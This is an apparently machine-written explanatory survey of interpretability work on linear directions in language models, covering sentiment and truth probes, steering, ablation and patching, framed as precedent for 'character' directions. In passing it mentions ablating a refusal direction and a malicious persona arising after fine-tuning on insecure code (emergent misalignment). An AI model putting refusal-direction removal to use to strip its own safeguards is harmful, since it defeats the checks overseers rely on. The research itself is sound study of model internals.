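# Refusal, truth and sentiment directions in language models as precedents for character directions

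## What a direction is and how one is tested

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. In 2023 and 2024, several groups reported that some abstract properties each correspond largely to a single direction in the space of these numbers. These properties include whether a passage is favourable or hostile, whether a statement is true, whether the model answers honestly, and whether it refuses a request. From 2025 on, others have reported directions for whole characters, such as a malicious persona that appears after further training on insecure code (emergent misalignment). Whether the earlier findings make character directions unsurprising depends on what "has a direction" means. Researchers use the phrase for at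 least five claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts each one off as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. Within a layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward part works on each token by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that after layer ℓ the vector for a token is

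h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream, and this view of the network goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream's value for one token at one layer is an activation. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final token's activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

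Directions are convenient to work with because each layer adds its output to the stream. What an early layer adds stays there for every later layer unless something cancels it, and an experimenter can add a vector in the middle of a run just as a layer does.

A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token of a large body of text, and it continues whatever text it gets. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on examples of an assistant who answers users and refuses some requests. Sentiment can be studied in base models, as Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did with the GPT-2 and Pythia families in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Honesty under instruction is harder to study in a model that has never learned to follow instructions, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used chat models for functions of this kind in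 *Representation Engineering*.

### From word vectors to a hypothesis

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and the point's position along it serves as a measure of some property. The same point has a position along thousands of other directions.

The idea that directions carry meaning predates today's language models and comes from word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reported that the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", is closest to "Queen" when the search excludes the three input words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, took ten pairs such as she–he and woman–man and found that one direction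 accounted for most of the variance among the ten differences. Other evidence was more mixed. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) objected that the analogy test doesn't distinguish a consistent offset between words from the fact that certain words already lie close together. Analogies computed with GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, were correct for 75% of one collection but under 30% of a larger one. The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to neural networks in general, proposing that they represent features of their input as directions. There are known counterexamples to its strong form, which covers all features. The weak form covers only some features, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that hardly anything could refute it, because a defender can always reply that a feature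 that failed the test was not one of those covered.

### Finding a direction and intervening on it

To find a direction, an experimenter collects two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest and, ideally, in little else. The simplest method, difference in means, averages the activations on each set and subtracts one average from the other. A second method trains a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to distinguish the two sets. The usual probe is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an activation a has the property as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + c))), where c is a constant and the list of weights w is the direction. Zou and colleagues mostly used a third method, principal component analysis, which takes the differences between paired activations and finds the direction along which these differences vary most.

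Researchers commonly test a direction with three interventions. Addition, or steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Removal, or ablation, subtracts an activation's component along the direction. Patching replaces an activation with the one from another input, for example putting an activation from "This movie was great" into a run on "This movie was terrible". Directional patching, which matters more here, replaces only the component along one direction.

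This example uses activations with two numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose texts with the property have an average activation of (4, 3), texts without it have an average of (0, 0), and a new text has the activation a = (5, 0). For the patching row, another input has the activation a* = (1, 2).

| Step | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | d = μ₁ − μ₀ | (4, 3) |
| Unit vector (same direction, length 1) | u = d / ‖d‖ | (0.8, 0.6) |
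| Score of the activation | a · u | 4 |
| Removal | a − (a · u)u | (1.8, −2.4) |
| Addition of the difference | a + d | (9, 3) |
| Directional patching | a − (a · u)u + (a* · u)u | (3.4, −1.2) |

The two class averages score 5 and 0. The new text scores 4, which is above the midpoint of 2.5, so a threshold there would classify it as having the property. Removing the direction brings the score to 0, and adding it brings the score to 9, almost twice that of a typical text with the property. This illustrates a standing worry about steering, which is that it can push activations to values no text would produce. Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of the technique for this reason. Patching is safer in this respect because the value it inserts comes from a real input.

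The length of d affects the result of addition but not of removal. Adding twice the difference, for example, would give (13, 6). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with the main study of refusal. Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at its full length but rescaled it to unit length before removing it, and they counted both results as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but argue that addition uses a vector with a length, while removal uses only the line it lies along, so success with one does not automatically support a claim about the other.

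### Four tests

Zou and colleagues sort experiments on a direction into four kinds. A correlation test checks whether scores along the direction predict the property, preferably on texts unlike those used to find it. A manipulation test strengthens or weakens the component along the direction and checks whether behaviour changes accordingly, which is evidence of a causal effect. A termination test removes the component and measures how much performance suffers, as lesion studies do in neuroscience. This bears on whether the direction is necessary. A recovery test removes the concept completely, restores only this direction, and measures how much performance returns, which bears on whether the direction is sufficient. The test is informative only if more than the direction itself was removed, because otherwise putting it back just restores the original activation.

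The same paper shows that a direction can do well on one test and poorly on another. Zou and colleagues took pairs of short scenarios, one of which leaves the person in it better off, and derived several directions for this concept of utility from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a chat model. They then ran every test except recovery. The logistic-regression probe read the concept most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing its direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. Another direction, called Prompt Difference, did well at both reading and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The difference in means did best across the three tests.

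Zou and colleagues scored steering by cutting 250 scenarios off in the middle, having the model write 40 more tokens with the direction added and again with it subtracted, and using a sentiment classifier to judge which continuation was more positive. A direction that only made the prose more cheerful would have passed, so failures on this test are more informative than passes. The logistic-regression direction failed it.

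A direction that reads a property well can steer poorly, most simply because the activations can contain a property that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, and a probe tests only formation. There is also a geometrical reason. Suppose the first of two numbers carries the property plus some noise, and the second carries only the same noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), since subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise. The difference in means is (1, 0), because the noise averages out. Steering along the probe's weights would therefore also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with the property. Yao and colleagues describe the general case, in which redescribing the activation space with an invertible matrix A turns a difference in means d into Ad, whereas probe weights w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to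 give the same readings. Although the two lists have the same length, one cannot replace the other without a further assumption about how to measure angles.

Steering can also change a behaviour when removal does not. The model may carry the same information along several directions, so that removing one leaves the others to produce the behaviour, or a large push may cause the behaviour through a mechanism that ordinary inputs never activate. Removal can also have an effect when steering does not, because a behaviour may require a component without getting stronger as more of it is added. Removal can lower performance simply by damaging the model, so a drop is weak evidence until the experimenter has also removed a random direction and tested the model on unrelated tasks.

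### Five claims in one phrase

With these tools it is possible to say what "has a direction" might assert:

1. One can read the property: scores along the direction tell texts that have it from texts that lack it.
2. One can steer with it: adding the direction brings the behaviour on, and subtracting it holds the behaviour back.
3. Removal abolishes the property: without this component the model no longer shows the behaviour.
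4. One dimension is enough: no other direction carries a share of the property worth mentioning.
5. Training moves the model along it: when fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changes the behaviour, it does so by shifting activations along this direction.

The correlation test corresponds to reading a direction, the manipulation test to steering with it, and the termination test to removing it. The recovery test comes closest to testing the claim about dimension. None of the four tests covers training, because they all leave the model's weights unchanged.

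Even the claim about reading, the weakest of these, needs careful wording. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, place in the network, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on records of Othello games. It represented the pieces linearly as "mine" and "yours", and linear probes for those categories were 99% accurate. The experimenters had first tried probes for black and white, which were right only 62–75% of the time and seemed to count against the hypothesis. The place in the network matters because most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, whereas the mathematical arguments for expecting it apply only to the last one.

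Side effects complicate claims about steering. In practice, feature directions are rarely at right angles to one another, so pushing an activation along one also moves it along others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can drift from layer to layer and that magnitudes may saturate. Getting truer answers by adding a "truth" vector shows that the vector affects truthfulness, but it may also affect tone, length and confidence, and the experimenter has to check for these separately.

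Removing a direction can leave the information it carried recoverable from the rest of the vector, and the classic example comes from word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had set the gender component of ordinary words such as "nurse" to zero, using the same projection as in the table above. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female before the change. They trained a non-linear classifier on the altered vectors of 1,000 of these words and used it to predict the original leaning of the other 4,000. It was right 88.88% of the time, compared with 98.25% on the unaltered vectors. Words with similar stereotypes still lay near one another, which was enough for the classifier.

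This is less surprising given that removing a difference in means makes the averages of the two classes coincide but can leave other differences between them. Still, Gonen and Goldberg measured information that an outside classifier could recover, whereas a language model's later layers are already fixed and may be unable to use what remains. Removal could therefore abolish a behaviour while leaving many traces of the property behind. For refusal or malice, people usually care about the behaviour, so the result is a reason to test behaviour directly and to be cautious about saying that a property is gone.

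A difference in means always returns exactly one vector, whether the property has one dimension or ten, so an experimenter can easily assume that the property has one dimension without noticing. If a property occupied a plane, one pair of datasets would pick out one line in that plane, which might work well for reading and steering on similar texts, but another pair would pick out a different line. A property can be linear and still have several dimensions. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their method for a gender subspace (the space that several directions span together) of any number of dimensions. Yao and colleagues point to days of the week and months, which some models arrange in a circle, so no single direction can represent them. To support the claim that a property has one dimension, an experimenter has to look for further directions and fail to find useful ones.

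The earlier studies had least occasion to claim that training moves a model along a direction, but this claim matters for characters because the main observation there is that a model changes after fine-tuning. To test it, researchers can run the same texts through the model before and after training, average the change in activations, and measure how much of it lies along the direction. In the two-number example, a shift of (3, 4) has length 5 and a component of 4.8 along the unit vector (0.8, 0.6), so nearly all of the movement is in the expected direction. A shift of (3, −4) is just as long but has a component of 0. Fine-tuning could produce either shift with the same change in behaviour, or it could leave activations at that layer unchanged and alter how later layers respond to them. Zou and colleagues did fine-tune some models, but their training objective penalised activations for falling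 short of a target that they had already shifted along the chosen vector. It is unsurprising that training can move a model along a direction when the objective rewards that movement, and this leaves open whether training on something else, such as insecure code, would do the same without such an objective.

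## Sentiment, tested by swapping activations

A well-known finding about sentiment predates today's language models. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary, on over 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of the 4,096 numbers in the summary tracked sentiment. They classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy using a threshold on that number alone, against 92.88% with all 4,096. The network wrote favourable reviews when they fixed the number at 1 and hostile ones when they fixed it at −1. The other numbers also held substantial information about sentiment, contrary to their inference that this one held almost all of it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2025), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the sentiment number and trained a new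 classifier on the rest. Accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, went from 91.76% to 91.87%. A random 100 of the numbers usually did better than the sentiment number alone.

Like Gonen and Goldberg's result for word vectors, this correction concerns what a new classifier can recover and gives little evidence about which numbers the network itself uses. Tigges and colleagues directly studied what transformers use, and looked for directions of any orientation instead of single numbers.

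### Fitting the direction

The experimenters used GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of the prompts came from one template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled the two gaps with either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, and the model should continue with a word that matches, such as "great" or "terrible". They fitted directions to the activations at the adjective and kept the verbs for testing.

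Three of the five fitting methods are difference in means, logistic regression and principal component analysis. The fourth, k-means, sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels for which adjectives are positive, and uses the line between the cluster centres as the direction. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), is the only one that takes the model's output into account. It adjusts a direction step by step until swapping the component along it changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

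Tigges and colleagues compared the results using the cosine between each pair of directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines ranged from 0.73 (k-means and DAS) to 0.99 (logistic regression and difference in means), while a random direction's cosine with any of the five never exceeded 0.03. The researchers concluded that all five methods were approximating the same direction. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because all five methods used the same adjectives and would share any quirk of that list. The agreement also varies between models. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports cosines of 0.46 to 0.85 for Gemma-2B and as low as 0.30 for StableLM-3B.

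The direction generalised well beyond the template. With k-means, 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives were enough to produce a direction whose extreme values made sense on ordinary web text and, in Pythia-1.4b, on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. Tigges and colleagues then took the 0.1% of web tokens with the highest scores and the 0.1% with the lowest, and compared the direction's classifications with labels from GPT-4. Accuracy ranged from 78% for k-means to 89% for logistic regression. They made only a cursory human check of the labels, and the test did not cover the tokens between the two extremes, which are the great majority.

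The negation test suggests that, by the later layers of GPT-2 small, a direction fitted to adjectives reflects what a phrase means in context, not just the dictionary sentiment of each word. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the words "fail" and "doubt" score negative in the first couple of layers and positive a few layers later, while "like" changes from positive to negative. Across 27 such examples, the negated word's score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of cases for directions found with k-means, 89% with difference in means and 78% with principal component analysis.

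### Swapping one component

All of this is evidence about reading. For evidence of a causal effect, Tigges and colleagues relied mainly on directional patching, which works as follows:

1. Take two prompts of the same length and form but opposite sentiment, such as a review with "incredible" and "enjoyed" and one with "horrible" and "hated".
2. Run the model on the positive prompt and save its activations.
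3. Run it on the negative prompt. At a chosen layer, replace each activation's component along the sentiment direction with the component from the saved run, and leave everything at right angles to the direction alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Compare the logits of five positive continuations ("great", "amazing" and so on) with those of five negative ones.

The difference between the two average logits gives two measures. The first is how often the patch reverses the sign of the difference, so that the model favours the opposite verdict. The second is how far the patch moves the difference, where 100% means it ends up the same size with the opposite sign. If the model favoured negative words by 2 before the patch, favouring positive words by 2 afterwards would count as 100%, and having no preference would count as 50%.

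For the toy reviews, the experimenters used adjectives that had not been used to fit the directions. For real text, they excluded the 17% of Treebank phrases that Pythia-1.4b misclassified and made 460 pairs from the rest. They did not refit the directions. The table gives each method's best result across layers.

| Direction | Toy predictions flipped | Treebank predictions flipped | Treebank shift in logit difference |
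|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 95.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% | 35.9% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A direction learned from a handful of templated sentences reverses more than half of the model's classifications of real reviews, which is impressive, especially as a random direction reverses almost none. The drop from 100% is just as important, and part of it may come from the pairing. Paired toy reviews differ only in their key words, but the experimenters matched Treebank phrases by length alone, so a strongly negative word in one phrase may line up with "the" in the other, and the swap then brings over a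 neutral value. The rest of the drop presumably reflects sentiment that this direction doesn't carry.

Directions with a high cosine similarity can still differ in their effects, as the gap between DAS and the simpler methods suggests. The DAS direction and the difference in means have a cosine of 0.87 in GPT-2 small and 0.86 in Pythia-2.8b, according to Tigges and colleagues. Both values correspond to an angle of about 30 degrees. In Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction flipped three times as many Treebank verdicts. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to produce the effect that the test measures. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that it may overfit or push activations to unnatural values, and they include the simpler methods as a check.

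The results for two and three dimensions are the study's main evidence that one dimension is enough. A plane can contain the best single direction, so when it does worse on new text, the extra dimension has probably picked up something specific to the training sentences. In GPT-2 small, too, adding dimensions improved the fit on the training adjectives but not on a different kind of story. These results don't show that sentiment in general has only one dimension, because the planes were also fitted to the toy reviews. If real reviews use a second dimension that the template never varies, fitting to the template would not find it. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they have found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions for different tasks, and they suspect that the feature would split into more specific ones.

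They also considered whether positive and negative sentiment have separate directions, and concluded that the question has no definite answer. They found another direction, x, for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. Adding the sentiment direction y to it gives a direction for positive words, p = x + y, and subtracting y gives one for negative words, n = x − y. Conversely, x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2, so both pairs of directions span the same plane.

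### Removal, and where sentiment sits

The removal test used Pythia-2.8b and Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the component along the DAS direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. On longer film reviews from IMDB, removing the DAS component in the same way reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%.

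This is a stronger result than deletion of the sentiment neuron, because the experimenters retrained nothing after removing the direction, and the model lost most of its ability to judge sentiment.

Some of that ability depended on tokens with no sentiment of their own. Removing the direction only at commas cut accuracy by 18 points to 82%, a loss of 36% of the above-chance accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also replaced the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation, which cut accuracy by 19 points. The similar losses suggest that this direction carries nearly all the information that the task uses at commas.

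They call this storage the summarization motif and studied it with short stories about two people. In one, Carl hates parties and avoids them, while "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible". Both are then invited to a gala, and the text breaks off at "Jack feels very". The model should continue with "excited" for Jack and "nervous" for Carl. This time they swapped all the information that attention takes from selected tokens, so the experiment tests where sentiment is stored, not how many dimensions it has. Swapping the phrases before the punctuation reduced the logit difference by 38%, swapping only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, and swapping both reduced it by 75%. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of the phrases, compared with 0.29 times without the added text.

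Names also store sentiment. Several attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part) copied information from the comma after "loves parties" to the second mention of Jack's name and to "feels", where later heads used it. In the film reviews, GPT-2 small used the final "movie" in a similar way. Measuring a direction only at the emotive words, or only at the last token, can therefore miss part of what the model uses.

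### What one direction leaves over

Templated reviews all have much the same style. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the style as well in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o describe 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, with both a good and a bad outcome. It wrote each version in eight styles, four defined by tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic, restrained) and four by audience (specialists, the general public, children, peers). They ran the resulting 3,536 texts through three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

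For each event and style, they subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from the activation for the good one. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get the shared sentiment direction. On held-out events, the average differences for the tone texts and for the audience texts were each almost parallel to this direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, so removing it left 83% to 91% of the length.

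These findings are compatible because averaging cancels whatever differs from pair to pair. If the direction accounts for a share s of the squared length of a pair's difference, the cosine between the two is √s, or about 0.41 to 0.55 here, and removing the direction leaves √(1 − s) of the length. A fifth of the squared length is still a remarkable share for one direction out of three or four thousand. But a high cosine between averages is no evidence that individual cases lie along the direction.

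Much of the remainder must come from the wording of particular events, but some of it is systematic. Du and colleagues could predict a text's tone or audience from it more accurately than with shuffled labels. Two dimensions captured 90% to 95% of the variation among the averages for the four tones, and likewise for the four audiences. Erasing these small subspaces from the differences left 46% to 64% of the tone or audience signal, while erasing random ones left nearly all of it. The erasure was done on stored vectors, so it doesn't show that the models use this structure when they judge sentiment.

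They did test behaviour, by steering Llama towards a different tone with a vector whose sentiment component had been removed. A GPT-4o judge preferred the steered sentence in 92.8% of comparisons with four controls, and 150 of 152 steered sentences kept the requested outcome. This is good evidence that tone can change while sentiment stays the same. It is weaker evidence about the remainder, because the remainder concerns how the contrast between good and bad outcomes shifts with tone, and the steering vector was made by averaging each tone over both.

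### Whose sentiment it is

Sentiment has a basic limitation as a precedent for character directions, because it is a property of the text the model is reading. In the party stories, the model distinguishes Jack's enthusiasm from Carl's dislike, and neither attitude is a disposition of the model. Tigges and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small's writing, by subtracting growing multiples of the sentiment direction until the continuation of a glowing review turned hostile. But a hostile ending to one review doesn't show that the model tends to be hostile about other subjects. Nobody in these studies tested for such a tendency, or fine-tuned a model and measured whether its activations moved along the direction.

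The patching and removal figures also come from small base models. Du and colleagues found the shared direction in larger chat models, but they again had the models read finished texts. Tigges and colleagues hoped their methods would eventually help detect deception, which is much closer to a disposition than sentiment is, but they wrote that a single "deception direction" was "a bit naive to postulate".

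## True and false statements, tested by transfer between datasets

Truth is harder to isolate than sentiment. A direction that separates "incredible" from "horrible" almost certainly has something to do with sentiment. But in most collections of simple statements, the true ones are also the more probable continuations and the ones most people believe, so a probe that separates "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Egypt" could be detecting any of these properties. Researchers have therefore tested truth directions mainly by transfer. They fit a direction to one set of statements and apply it to another, ideally one in which truth no longer correlates with probability or common belief.

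### Early probes and the word "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without using any labels for which answers are correct. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". From each activation they subtract the average for all the texts with the same answer, which is supposed to remove the difference between the two words themselves. They then fit a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average of

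(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Giving both versions 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25, while giving them 0.9 and 0.1 produces a loss of 0.01. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but didn't lower the probe's accuracy on it (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

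Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did use labels. They collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. The same doubt applies to what this network detects, even though it isn't a single direction.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on LLaMA-30b. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on other topics, was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. A classifier that had lost the signal would score about 50%, so the lower score suggests that it was responding to something that "not" doesn't change, even though "not" reverses the truth value. Adding the affirmative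 facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

CCS did no better on these statements and their negations, with accuracies of 50–57% (it can't score below 50%, because the experimenter picks the better of the two ways to label its output). In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to satisfy the formula above perfectly because each pair contains exactly one negation. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this but didn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even when the subtraction works, CCS relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

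Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that logical consistency could never distinguish truth from other properties. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. The same holds for any property in place of "commonly believed". Labels have a related problem, because researchers can label only statements they are sure are true or false, and most of these are widely believed and easy to verify.

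### Statements that separate truth from probability

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with better data, using short, unambiguous statements written from fixed templates. Separate datasets cover number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), the locations of cities, and translations of Spanish words. They also wrote negated versions of the city and translation statements. They worked with LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and measured how truth correlates with the log probability that the 70B model assigns to each statement.

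| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Spanish translations, negated | −0.89 |

The negative correlations make sense because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that detects probable text should therefore fail on the datasets of negated statements.

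To decide where to fit their probes, Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between a true statement and a false one. In the 13B model, the activations at the statement's last word and at its full stop affected whether the model then labelled it true. Tigges and colleagues had similarly found sentiment stored at punctuation. Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes there, using statements alone, without asking the model whether they were true.

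Marks and Tegmark's results depended on the size of the model. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along the opposite direction to "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model both kinds separated along a common direction. We would expect the 13B pattern if the direction tracked whether the first number is bigger, since a bigger first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. Training on both kinds of statement removes that shortcut. Probes trained this way on the 13B and 70B models were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. This is striking because number comparisons and word translations have hardly anything in common except that they can be true or false.

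Accuracy on the translations doesn't show that a probe detects truth rather than probability, because the two correlate at 0.95 there. As a better test, Marks and Tegmark used a control with no factual statements. They took 10,000 passages of model-generated text, ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell the two apart. These probes were also accurate on the translations, but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are anti-correlated. By contrast, adding negated statements about cities to the truth probes' training data improved their accuracy mainly on negated translations. The truth probes evidently detect something other than probability, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish it from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because their statements are all uncontroversial.

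### Mass-mean probing

The study also compared ways of fitting the direction. Marks and Tegmark call one of them mass-mean probing, which uses the difference in means, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as a probe. After the activations are centred, the probe estimates the probability that a statement with activation x is true as σ(θᵀx), where σ is the logistic function. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they use σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x) instead. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the activation vary together among statements with the same truth value.

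This correction explains why logistic regression can give a different direction from the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, then with unlimited data logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. Suppose true and false statements differ by (1, 0) on average, and within each class the two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Logistic regression would then give a multiple of (1, −0.9), which is about 42 degrees away from the difference in means. The tilt cancels variation from other features, as in the noise example in the first section.

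### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the directions affect what the model outputs. They gave it two Spanish translation statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third without a label. When the third statement was false, they added the direction to the activations at the end of it, and when it was true, they subtracted the direction. For each statement they recorded the difference D between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. The normalised indirect effect for turning false into true is

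(average D for false statements after the addition − average D for false statements) / (average D for true statements − average D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the addition changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. If D was −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the addition raised D for false statements to 0.3, the effect would be 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. The effect of turning true into false is calculated the same way, with the roles of true and false statements exchanged.

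| Direction fitted to | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
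| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the two directions fitted to cities classify the translations about equally well, but adding the mass-mean direction has five or six times the effect. Some of this difference may be due to the size of the vectors added. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe. For mass-mean probing, this means adding the whole difference in means, while for logistic regression it means adding only the part of that difference along the probe's direction, which has a length of 0.74 instead of 1 in the example above. The gap in effect also largely disappears in the 70B model.

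More accurate classification didn't guarantee a larger effect either. A probe trained on both kinds of number comparison classifies translations better than one trained only on "larger than". But in the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from both kinds had effects of 0.26 and 0.53, compared with 0.71 and 0.79 for the direction from "larger than" alone.

A control direction, fitted to text with likely and unlikely endings instead of true and false statements, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. For turning false into true, it worked almost as well as the direction fitted to cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability on the translations may be responsible, but they leave the question open. All these interventions used translations without "not", so a push towards "probable" and a push towards "true" would change the label in the same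 way. Repeating the experiment on the negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would have separated the two. The evidence for a causal effect comes from statements on which truth and probability nearly coincide, so the evidence that the direction is about truth comes mostly from the classification results.

### Whether negation needs a second direction

The failure on "not" still needed an explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are involved. They took statements on six topics, with a negated version of each, and approximated the activation in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B as

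a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

In this formula, μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. Along t_P, true statements score higher than false ones when they are affirmative, but lower when they contain a negation.

Under this formula, a probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P, whereas negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The probe's ability to separate negated statements therefore depends on

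(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

The probe gets negated statements systematically wrong if t_P is longer than t_G, does no better than chance on them if the two are equally long, and transfers to them if t_G is longer. A longer t_P would produce accuracies below 50%, like those Levinstein and Herrmann found.

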